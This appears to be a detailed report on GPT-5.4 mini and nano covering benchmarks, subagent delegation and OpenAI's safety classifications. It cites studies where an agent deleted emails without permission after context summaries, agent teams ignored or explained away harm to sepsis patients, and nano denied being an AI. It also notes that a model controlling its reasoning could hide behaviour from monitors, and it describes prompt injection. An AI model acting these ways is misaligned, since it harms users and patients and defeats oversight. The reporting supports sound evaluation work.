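OmniDocBench tests how well a model turns a page into text. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026), which uses a later version of the test, describes it as covering ordinary text, tables, formulas and the order in which a person would read the parts of the page. OpenAI reported the average error, where 0 is perfect. The error is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, relative to its length.

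On a 2,000-character page of plain text, mini's error of 0.1263 would mean about 250 corrections, and nano's error of 0.2419 would mean about 480. In practice, there are probably more errors in tables and formulas than in simple paragraphs.

OpenAI switched reasoning off for this test to reflect cheap, fast use. This is the only launch result for mini and nano at their default setting, so it is the most realistic one for a company that processes documents in bulk. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-5 mini, so OpenAI presumably tested it at minimal effort.

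Nano is therefore a poor replacement for GPT-5 mini in work with images, although it beat the older model on all eight tests of coding, tool use and reasoning. It is also no cheaper than GPT-5 mini for large images.

An outside study tested mini on scanned medical forms. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often it read the scores correctly from tests that doctors use to check memory and thinking. With one worked example in the prompt, its accuracy was:

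| Form | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MMSE | 97.5% |
| Mini-Cog, instruction page | 94.7% |
| MoCA | 91.1% |
| Mini-Cog, clock-drawing page | 68.7% |

The worked example improved accuracy by 23.1% on the clock-drawing page and by less than 2% on the other forms. Mini beat the older GPT-4.1 mini on most forms but not on the clock page. Mini got nearly a third of the clock pages wrong. An average over all four forms would not show this, so a clinic would need to test each type of form separately.

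A specialised program may be a better choice than any general model for documents full of tables. In *Dr. DocBench* (2026), a test with more difficult documents, the specialised MinerU 2.5 reproduced tables better than all the general models tested, including the full-size GPT-5.5.

### Finding the right item in a long text

In older tests of long texts, the model had to find one odd sentence hidden in a large document. This became too easy. In April 2025, even GPT-4.1 nano could do it in texts of up to 1 million tokens.

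OpenAI then introduced MRCR (Multi-Round Coreference). The model receives a long, artificial conversation in which a user asks for many pieces of writing, some of them several times in the same words. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of the answers, such as the third poem about tapirs. The conversation also contains distractions, such as a short story about tapirs or a poem about frogs. OpenAI's launch results are for the hardest version, with eight identical requests.

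| Length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | Mini | Nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | – | – | – |
| 32,000–64,000 | 90.5% | – | – | – |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 33.6% | 33.1% | 19.4% |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | – | – | – |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | – | – | – |

The percentages measure how similar the model's text is to the correct text, according to *OpenAI MRCR*, part of the documentation for the testing tool EvalScope. A model that picks the wrong tapir poem can still get some credit for words that poem shares with the right one. Mini therefore probably found the right item in fewer than 47.7% of cases.

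On long texts, mini scored higher than GPT-5 mini but closed only about a quarter of the gap between that model and GPT-5.4, a smaller share than on any of the coding, tool use or reasoning tests. Its score on texts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens was lower than GPT-5.4's score on texts about four times as long. Mini was also hardly better than nano, so paying more for mini makes little sense if the main difficulty of a job is the length of the text.

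### Following links through a long text

A careful reader could solve an MRCR problem by going through the text once and counting the poems. Graphwalks problems are meant to need more than one pass. The test fills the prompt with a list of which points in a network link to which others. Each point has a meaningless code for a name. In the BFS (breadth-first search) version, the model has to name all the points a certain number of links away from a starting point. In the "parents" version, it has to name the points that link to a given one.

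The links can be anywhere in the list, so the model has to go back and forth through it, as a lawyer does when a clause refers to a definition that refers to an appendix.

| Test, up to 128,000 tokens | GPT-5.4 | Mini | Nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphwalks BFS | 93.1% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| Graphwalks parents | 89.8% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 64.3% |

Mini does outperform nano here, at least in the parents version, where nano scored 13.5 points lower than GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.4's BFS score fell to 21.4% on texts of more than 256,000 tokens.

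### What a 400,000-token window is good for

A model with a large context window may not use all of it well. Mini and nano did badly on MRCR between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's launch tables have no long-text scores for either model below 64,000 tokens, so it is unclear at what length they become unreliable.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to send mini 320,000 tokens and consistently got errors, which fits the probable input limit of 272,000 tokens.

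They then tested whether mini could summarise conversations of 220,000 tokens without losing the user's instructions, such as to delete no emails until the user confirms. Mini's summaries kept the instruction in between 6.7% and 98% of cases, depending on the type of conversation and the prompt. In a separate experiment with an open-weight OpenAI model, an agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions after such a summary, and in none before it.

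The simplest way for developers to work around these weaknesses is to search the documents first and send only the relevant passages, which the file search tool can do for both models. This is also cheaper. At launch prices and without caching, a question with 200,000 tokens of documents costs 15 cents on mini, and one with 10,000 tokens costs less than a cent. Search works well for finding the notice period in a contract, but less well for checking whether two contracts contradict each other, because the relevant passages may share no obvious words.

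If the model has to read everything, the developer can split the text, ask the model the same question about each part and combine the answers. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), a system that divided texts among several model instances scored above 76% even at 4 million tokens. The system used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model than mini, so mini might do worse. Splitting can also separate a clause from the definition it depends on, and overlapping the parts helps only if the clause and definition are close together.

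Some problems disappear if ordinary software does part of the work. A program can number the items in a long conversation before sending it, so the model can look for "poem 3" without counting. It can also store the user's instructions separately and add them again after each summary. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect such instructions, and their system kept more than 90% of them in conversations of about 100,000 tokens.

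For jobs that depend on connecting information across a long text, GPT-5.4 is the safest choice of the three. A developer can test whether mini is good enough by asking it questions with known answers, with 10,000, 50,000 and 150,000 tokens of the company's own documents in the prompt.

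## Using a large model to direct small ones

OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 mini as a helper for GPT-5.4. The large model plans a job, and several small ones do most of the reading. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) found that a similar team of other models solved as many coding tasks as the large model alone, at 38% to 57% of the cost. The study did not test GPT-5.4 mini, so how much money it would save in this role is uncertain.

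### How subagents work in Codex

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 can handle "planning, coordination, and final judgment" in Codex while mini subagents work at the same time on narrower subtasks, such as searching a codebase, reviewing a large file or processing supporting documents. Subagents became generally available in Codex only a day before mini came out. In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, Willison found them very similar to those in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

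One purpose of using subagents is to keep the main conversation short. During a long job, search results, test logs and error messages can bury the user's requirements. OpenAI's guide *Subagents* calls this context pollution. A subagent runs the searches and tests in a separate conversation and returns a summary, so GPT-5.4 doesn't have to read the raw output.

For example, a developer might ask Codex to use three subagents to review a change to a program. One looks for security risks, one for missing tests and one for code that will be hard to maintain. Codex waits for all three to finish, and the main model combines their findings into one answer that names the relevant files.

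Codex starts subagents only when the user asks for them. OpenAI advises users to state how to divide the work, whether to wait for every result and what each subagent should return. Codex chooses the model if the user doesn't. In May 2026, OpenAI said Codex might favour mini for fast searches.

Each subagent receives a task, standing instructions, a model, a reasoning effort and a set of permissions. Users can save everything except the task in a file. A second guide titled *Subagents*, from OpenAI, includes a sample file for a subagent that uses mini at medium effort to look things up in technical documentation. Its instructions are to answer concisely, with links or exact references, and not to change the code. It also has read-only access, so it could not change the code even if it ignored its instructions.

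To run many similar jobs, Codex can start one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet. Every subagent gets the same instructions, filled in with the details from its row, and must report its result exactly once. If one stops without reporting, Codex marks an error in that row.

By default, Codex runs at most six subagents at a time, and they cannot start subagents of their own. OpenAI recommends them mainly for reading and testing, because agents that edit the same code at once can make conflicting changes.

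ChatGPT subscribers could use mini subagents in Codex only until the end of August. Nano was available only through the API, so developers who wanted nano subagents probably had to write their own coordinating program.

### What delegation can save

Suppose a developer wants to find the cause of a bug in a large program. The token counts below are assumptions, and the costs use launch prices without caching.

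| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 working alone | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | $6.50 |
| GPT-5.4 as coordinator | 200,000 | 40,000 | $1.10 |
| Mini subagents | 2,000,000 | 120,000 | $2.04 |
| Coordinator and subagents together | 2,200,000 | 160,000 | $3.14 |

The team uses more tokens than GPT-5.4 alone but costs 52% less, because mini does most of the reading at a lower price.

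Repeated work can remove this saving. If the subagents had to do everything twice, the job would cost $5.18, still less than $6.50, but doing it three times would cost $7.22. The saving would also disappear if GPT-5.4 read about two-thirds of the material itself to check the reports.

In the worst case, the team fails and GPT-5.4 has to start again alone, which brings the total cost to $9.64. With these numbers, delegation saves money on average only if the team fails in fewer than about 52% of jobs.

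Mini could also do the whole job alone. With the same token counts as GPT-5.4, this would cost $1.95, so a developer has reason to test whether mini needs a coordinator.

### Experiments with mixed teams

Gu and Lin had GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's newer large models, hand searches and test runs to Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a single workstation. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 29 of 50 long coding tasks both alone and with the helper, but using the helper cut the average cost per task from $2.11 to $0.81. Both figures take caching into account, and the second includes the helper's API price. On 694 search questions, the large model got 663 right either way, and its own cost, excluding the helper's, fell by 59% when it used the helper.

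Delegation helped less on short tasks. When GPT-6.1 Sol alone needed fewer than 25 calls, delegation typically cut its cost by about 40%, but raised it on 11% of the tasks. Delegation was also slower. The median long task took 38 minutes instead of 25, although the times depended on the computer that ran the helper.

Much of the saving came from a short instruction in which Gu and Lin told the lead model to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself and ask for reports of at most 150 words. They also tried a much smaller helper, MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. The figures below compare GPT-6.1 Sol's cost in each set-up with its cost when working alone.

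| Model running the subagents | Instruction | Tasks solved, of 50 | Cost of GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 28 | 55% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | No | 22 | 51% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Yes | 30 | 34% |

The instruction saved 40% even without a small model, so it is worth trying better instructions before changing models. With the instruction, MiniCPM5-2B was as useful a helper as Qwen3.8-27B, although the 2B model solved none of the 30 long tasks it tried alone. If that also holds for OpenAI's models, nano might be good enough for some of the work OpenAI suggested for mini, at just over a quarter of the price.

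*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested a team closer to OpenAI's arrangement. GPT-5.6 Sol led workers running GPT-5.6 Luna, the model OpenAI recommends in place of mini in Codex. In each of 200 tasks, the agents received a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and had to write a program that behaved the same way.

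Teams of only GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. When Luna workers only explored the program and planned, leaving Sol to write the code, the team got 47.5% of that improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna workers wrote code, the team scored lower than Sol alone. Small models therefore seem more useful for gathering information than for writing the final product.

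A weaker lead was also hard to make up for. Luna workers led by the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra scored about 10% lower than Sol alone. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) attributes most of a team's performance to the coordinating model. In its experiments, letting subagents reason helped little or even lowered results, so mini subagents may not need the medium reasoning effort set in OpenAI's sample file.

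*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a manager directing GPT-5 mini, the predecessor of GPT-5.4 mini. Sonnet could not open the code and had to rely on GPT-5 mini's reports. The pair fixed 62% of 200 software bugs, compared with 60% for Sonnet alone and 51% for GPT-5 mini alone. Liu estimated that Sonnet used about 6,600 tokens per bug as a manager and 30,000 when working alone.

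The pair fixed only 53% when Sonnet just reviewed finished work, so most of the benefit came from directing the worker. On a subset of 50 bugs, GPT-5 mini fixed 44% alone and 42% when another GPT-5 mini managed it, a difference of one bug. The managed version used about five times as many tokens.

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested all 16 pairings of four models, including the full-size GPT-5.4, as planner and executor (the model that carries out the plan). With GPT-5.4 planning and the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 executing, the team scored 44 points higher on software bugs than a mix of the two single-model teams at the same cost. With the roles reversed, it scored 8 points lower than such a mix. On questions about financial documents, the choice of pair hardly mattered. The executor typically cost six times as much as the planner, so a cheaper executor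 saves more than a cheaper planner.

These experiments with mixed teams did not include GPT-5.4 mini. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tested mini and GPT-5.4 separately on proving that programs meet their specifications. In a system with a coordinator and subagents, GPT-5.4 solved 88.2% of the problems and mini solved 54.8%. Mini did about as well in a simpler set-up with one agent, which fits Liu's finding that a small model gains little from managing another copy of itself.

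### Which jobs are worth dividing

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams given the same computing budget, in 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. The models included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, but not GPT-5.4 mini.

Teams with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where one agent could study news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations. Coordinated teams scored 50% lower than single agents on a planning test based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, and 3% lower on fixing software bugs.

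Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 scores above that level on many coding tests, so giving it subagents is more likely to lower costs than to improve results.

### How a handover fails

A small model may do no useful work if its instructions are vague. When Liu's manager asked GPT-5 mini to investigate how two features of a program interacted, it often described what it planned to read and then stopped. It worked reliably only when given one specific instruction at a time, such as to find a named function in a named file and report how it works. In Samway and colleagues' system, each worker received only its own subtask. If the user had forbidden changes to a certain file and the lead left this out of the subtask, the worker would not have received the restriction.

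A subagent can also leave an important detail out of its summary. The fix for one of Liu's bugs needed an extra setting that was missing from the worker's reports, so the manager left it out of the plan. The pair fixed the bug only when the worker happened to notice the setting while editing.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) expresses this risk as a formula:

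I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

When agents write messages based on everything a single agent can read, those messages can never contain more information about the correct answer than the full text does.

GPT-5.4 makes poor use of very long texts, as its MRCR scores showed, so a good summary can still help it more than a million tokens of raw text would.

A wrong report can do more damage than an incomplete one. If mini reports that a function appears in one file when it appears in three, and GPT-5.4 accepts the report, it may update one file and break the other two. Gu and Lin warned the lead that reports could be wrong and told it to check any fact that a fix depended on. For search questions, their software checked whether quoted passages appeared in the cited documents. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the conclusion.

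The lead can also act on partial results or end the task while workers are still running, as some leads did in tests by Samway and colleagues. Teams that let the lead keep working while workers ran scored about 6 points lower than teams whose lead waited. The gap closed when the researchers told the lead to collect every report first.

Subagents can also change how carefully the lead model works. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a planner with specialist subagents raised GPT-5.5's score by 37 to 47 points on tests where the model had often answered without looking anything up. The same arrangement made an already careful agent more confident and less thorough.

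Finally, agents can duplicate each other's work or do unnecessary work. In the Minecraft test, one agent looked up a recipe, a second checked an inventory that all of them could see, and only the third did something necessary. Kim and colleagues estimated from the similarity of the agents' outputs that more than one agent worked on 41% of the subtasks in coordinated teams. These teams needed almost four times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. At that rate, the mini subagents in the cost example would cost about $7.50, more than using GPT-5.4 alone.

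### When nobody checks the whole

Even if every subagent does its own part well, the combined result can be unsafe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

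The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will work from the model's strength or from its results on another task.

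Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they discovered harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

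Some of the same researchers had found a similar problem earlier. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 mini, and concluded that agents working on a narrow part of a problem lose sight of ethical limits that apply to the whole.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. A group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agents' results, although teams of Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the news task.

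The study used only Claude models, and every agent in a team ran the same model, so it did not test GPT-5.4 with mini subagents. In OpenAI's arrangement, GPT-5.4 already makes the final decision, but it may base that decision mainly on summaries. A developer can include the overall requirements in every subagent's instructions and have GPT-5.4 test the finished program against them. If GPT-5.4 had to read another 100,000 tokens for that test, it would add 25 cents to the $3.14 job, plus the cost of GPT-5.4's output.

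## Safety tests and the cybersecurity classification

OpenAI applied extra cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.4 because of what the model might be able to do. It decided that GPT-5.4 mini was below the level that requires them, although mini scored nearly as high as GPT-5.4 on the two hacking tests OpenAI reported for both models. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for this decision, and it released no safety results for nano at launch.

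On launch day, OpenAI added an appendix with mini's results to the GPT-5.4 system card. It covers disallowed content and three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm. It also covers how well mini can control its written reasoning, because a model that is good at this could hide bad behaviour from anyone monitoring it.

### The Preparedness Framework

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI has other tests and rules for lesser harms, such as a chatbot insulting a user.

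The policy tracks three areas. A model has High capability in an area if it could significantly increase an existing danger.

| Area | What a model with High capability could do | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
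| Cybersecurity | Remove obstacles that now limit the scale of cyberattacks | The same, plus safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company |
| AI self-improvement | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls |

Security controls protect the model from theft. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and restricting who can use it. The level above High, called Critical, is for models that could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models even during development.

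Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a warning threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model is below High, that it has reached High, or that more research is needed. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

The group has to weigh all the evidence, so a test score alone does not settle the classification. Outsiders therefore need OpenAI's reasons as well as its scores to judge a decision. OpenAI promises to publish both for "major deployments". The appendix has scores for mini in all three areas but a written argument only for biology.

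### Disallowed content and users in distress

OpenAI tested mini's behaviour in conversation in two ways. One test checks whether the model's answers break OpenAI's rules on subjects such as harassment, violence and self-harm. Its examples are based on real conversations and built around cases that OpenAI's earlier models had not handled well.

In the other test, a simulated user talks to the model for many turns, and the conversation develops according to the model's answers. This can reveal problems that appear only after a long exchange. The test covers self-harm and suicide, emotional reliance on AI, and mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also describes these three subjects.

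These tests matter for mini because people with free ChatGPT accounts could use it, including people in distress.

The figures below are the share of answers that did not break the rules, taken from the OpenAI system card of 5 March. They are for the full-size GPT-5.4 and its predecessors, and mini's may differ. The appendix has separate tables for mini.

| Test and subject | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
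|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult examples: harassment | 70.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| Difficult examples: violence | 85.5% | 90.9% | 83.1% |
| Difficult examples: self-harm | 92.8% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Simulated users: mental health | 75.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Simulated users: emotional reliance | 85.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Simulated users: self-harm | 90.4% | 95.5% | 97.7% |

The scores on difficult examples help compare models, but they do not measure how often a model breaks the rules in normal use. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the difficult harassment examples. After testing the model on a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that about one answer in 2,100 would break the harassment rules.

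The scores for simulated users measure the share of single replies that are acceptable, so they can make a long conversation look safer than it is. If each reply had a 98.5% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 74% chance of being acceptable throughout. Real conversations should go better, because OpenAI designed the simulated users to be difficult.

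### Tests that OpenAI reported only for GPT-5.4

The appendix has no results for mini on several other safety tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4. Some of these tests cover tasks for which OpenAI recommended mini, such as coding and operating a computer.

One of these tests is for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works, such as an email. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% on attacks through connected services such as email, and 97.8% on attacks through function calls. Both sets of attacks came from data that OpenAI also used in training, so the model may do worse against new ones.

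Another test measures whether a model protects a user's files during long coding jobs that require it to undo its own changes. GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work in 53% of these difficult cases, compared with 8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. In a computer-use test, GPT-5.4 always handled confirmations for financial transactions correctly.

Mini might do better or worse on any of these. A developer who lets mini edit files can reduce the risk by keeping backups.

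### How OpenAI measures hacking ability

OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding serious security flaws, carrying out a whole operation, and working consistently enough to do large-scale damage or avoid discovery. It uses one test for each skill.

In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to solve a security puzzle to obtain hidden text. OpenAI used public challenges at the level of professional competitions. CVE-Bench measures how consistently the model can find and exploit known flaws in real web applications, in a closed test environment and without a description of the flaw. Cyber Range tests whether the model can plan and complete the many steps of a whole operation in a simulated computer network.

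| Test | GPT-5.4 | Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 88.23% | 81.32% |
| CVE-Bench | 86.27% | 83.33% |
| Cyber Range | 73.33% | – |

The capture-the-flag score counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. This hides much of the difference between a reliable model and an unreliable one. For example, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has a 93% chance of being credited with solving the challenge.

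The score also doesn't account for cost. At launch prices, 12 attempts with GPT-5.4 cost as much as 40 with mini, if each attempt uses the same number of tokens. An attacker with a fixed budget might therefore get more from mini than the 7-point gap suggests.

CVE-Bench is stricter because it gives no credit for succeeding on a later attempt. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each, for a total of 102 attempts. The published percentages correspond to 88 successes for GPT-5.4 and 85 for mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

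A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15 scenarios. Cyber Range is the most realistic of the three tests, but OpenAI acknowledges that it is easier than attacking a real, well-defended network. The simulated network has less irrelevant material to distract the model, and nobody is watching for an intruder.

### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High

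GPT-5.4 reached the warning thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High capability, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

An outside test shows why OpenAI was uncertain. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, tested GPT-5.4 on 11 long attack scenarios. The model solved five at least once, but its average success rate was 11%. It did much better on shorter challenges, with success rates of 48% to 88% depending on the type.

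Because of the classification, OpenAI added a two-stage monitoring system for GPT-5.4. A fast program first checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a reasoning model assesses how risky the answer is and whether the user may see it. Accounts that trigger many warnings can face human review, restrictions or a ban.

OpenAI expects this system to flag some legitimate security work too, because the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders. Companies that test their own systems can apply for fuller access through a programme that verifies who they are.

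OpenAI classed mini as below High, so the framework does not require these extra safeguards for it. OpenAI does not state in the appendix whether it used the monitoring system with mini anyway.

### What could explain mini's lower classification

According to OpenAI, a model must do very well on all three tests to count as High, and even that is not enough. Mini would therefore be below High if it missed the threshold on just one test. The system card does not give the thresholds, so readers cannot tell from the published scores whether mini missed one.

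It could have fallen short on capture the flag, where it scored 7 points below GPT-5.4. It is less likely to have fallen short on CVE-Bench, because the two models scored almost the same there.

The missing Cyber Range result is the most plausible explanation. That test separated OpenAI's models more clearly. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI also treated as High, passed 12 of the 15 scenarios. The earlier GPT-5.2, to which OpenAI had not applied the High cybersecurity safeguards, passed 7. OpenAI shows no result for it on four of the other eight.

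Mini is also weaker at long jobs in general. It was 15 points behind GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but only 3 points behind on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's published scores would fit a model that solves single puzzles well but struggles in a long operation, though this explanation is a guess. OpenAI may have tested mini on Cyber Range without publishing the result, or relied on other evidence.

Refusals also add uncertainty, because a model that refuses a task gets no credit even if it could have done it. For the biology tests, OpenAI gave mini a second set of scores that counted refusals as successes. It did not do this for the cybersecurity tests, so mini's real cybersecurity ability could be somewhat higher than its scores.

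None of this shows that the classification was wrong, because the two published tests cover only part of what High capability requires, and a model could do well on both without being able to carry out a large attack. But to check OpenAI's decision, a reader would need at least mini's Cyber Range result and the three thresholds.

### AI self-improvement

The self-improvement decision is easier to accept, because even GPT-5.4 did not reach High in this area. OpenAI published two results for mini.

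| Test | GPT-5.4 | Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench | 59.33% | 54.00% |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 4.16% | 7.5% |

In Monorepo-Bench, a model has to change OpenAI's own code, and hidden tests check the result. Mini scored about 5 points below GPT-5.4, similar to its gap on SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A uses problems that delayed OpenAI's own research. In each case, a team needed more than a day to find the cause, such as a small programming mistake that made a model train badly. The model being tested gets the code and records from the time and has to explain what went wrong.

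Mini's higher score on this test does not show that it is the better researcher. Each of the 20 problems is worth 5 percentage points, so mini's 7.5% means it solved 1.5 problems and GPT-5.4's 4.16% means it solved about 0.8. The fractions suggest that OpenAI averaged several attempts. The average difference is less than one problem, so a single lucky diagnosis could change the order.

The older GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score OpenAI reported in the system card, at 8.33%. All these models failed more than nine times out of ten, so the test shows they were poor at this kind of work, but it doesn't show which was best.

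OpenAI also tested GPT-5.4 on 30 data science competitions, where it did much better than earlier models. The appendix has no result for mini on that test.

### Nano and an outside test

OpenAI's launch announcement referred readers to the appendix for "the models' safeguards", but the appendix covers only mini, and the announcement has no safety results for nano either. OpenAI was more thorough in August 2025, when its GPT-5 system card included a nano model and referred readers to an appendix for evaluations of the models it did not discuss in detail.

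The framework may not have required separate tests. It applies to a new model if the model could plausibly reach a threshold and existing safeguards do not cover the risk. Nano scored lower than mini on every test in the launch tables, so if mini is below High, nano probably is too.

That argument applies only to dangerous abilities. A weaker model is not necessarily better at refusing a harmful request or responding to someone who is suicidal, and it may be worse at recognising a problem. People use nano through other companies' products, so those companies have to test such conversations themselves.

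One outside test covers both models. *Oh Baby*, an article by teloslab, reports that the Telos project gave mini and nano 58 single prompts in 11 categories, including manipulation and mental health, and then ran further tests. The article criticises nano and compares its behaviour with that alleged in a lawsuit about Google's Gemini. According to the lawsuit, Gemini kept up a fictional human identity, denied being an AI and treated the user's doubts as a sign of illness.

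This result gives developers a reason to test how nano answers when a user sincerely asks whether it is human, especially in a product that gives it a name and personality. It is weak evidence of how often nano goes wrong, because the project used only 58 prompts across 11 categories, about five per category, and its own scoring system. teloslab also gives the wrong release date for the two models, 6 April instead of 17 March.

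### Later small models

In May 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It was the first of the company's Instant models, the faster models that answer ordinary ChatGPT questions, to be classed this way, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same classification to all three sizes of GPT-5.6, including Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* kept it for new versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI did not class any of these models as High in self-improvement.

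In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra, one of its largest models, came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

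OpenAI recommended that Codex users move from GPT-5.4 mini, which is below High in cybersecurity, to GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI treats as High. OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each GPT-5.6 model. A team that used mini to look for security flaws in its own code should include some of those requests when it tests Luna, to check whether the safeguards block them.

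## Why OpenAI judged the biological risk to be lower

OpenAI placed GPT-5.4 mini below High capability in biology because mini did about as well on automated biology tests as the full-size GPT-5, which OpenAI no longer considered High. OpenAI had changed its mind about GPT-5 after a trial in which AI models gave beginners little help with laboratory work. The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not make a large difference to beginners, but weaker evidence about mini, which did not exist at the time.

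To count as High in biology, a model must give novices, OpenAI's term for people with basic training, meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures this help against what novices could have done with the tools available in 2021. It sets no figure for "meaningful", so it has to judge how much help qualifies.

### The steps of the argument

1. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution. It had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe harm, but it thought the model was close to that level and wanted safeguards ready for stronger versions.
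2. In February 2026, researchers published the results of the laboratory trial. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High after all.
3. OpenAI compared mini with GPT-5 on four automated tests and found their biology abilities "closely comparable".
4. It therefore placed mini below High too.

OpenAI did not extend this argument to its stronger models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 kept their High classification because they were more capable in biology than GPT-5. Later small models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, are also classified as High, so GPT-5.4 mini is an exception.

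### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with very little laboratory experience. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

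For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours a day. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave no instruction in the methods. The AI group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

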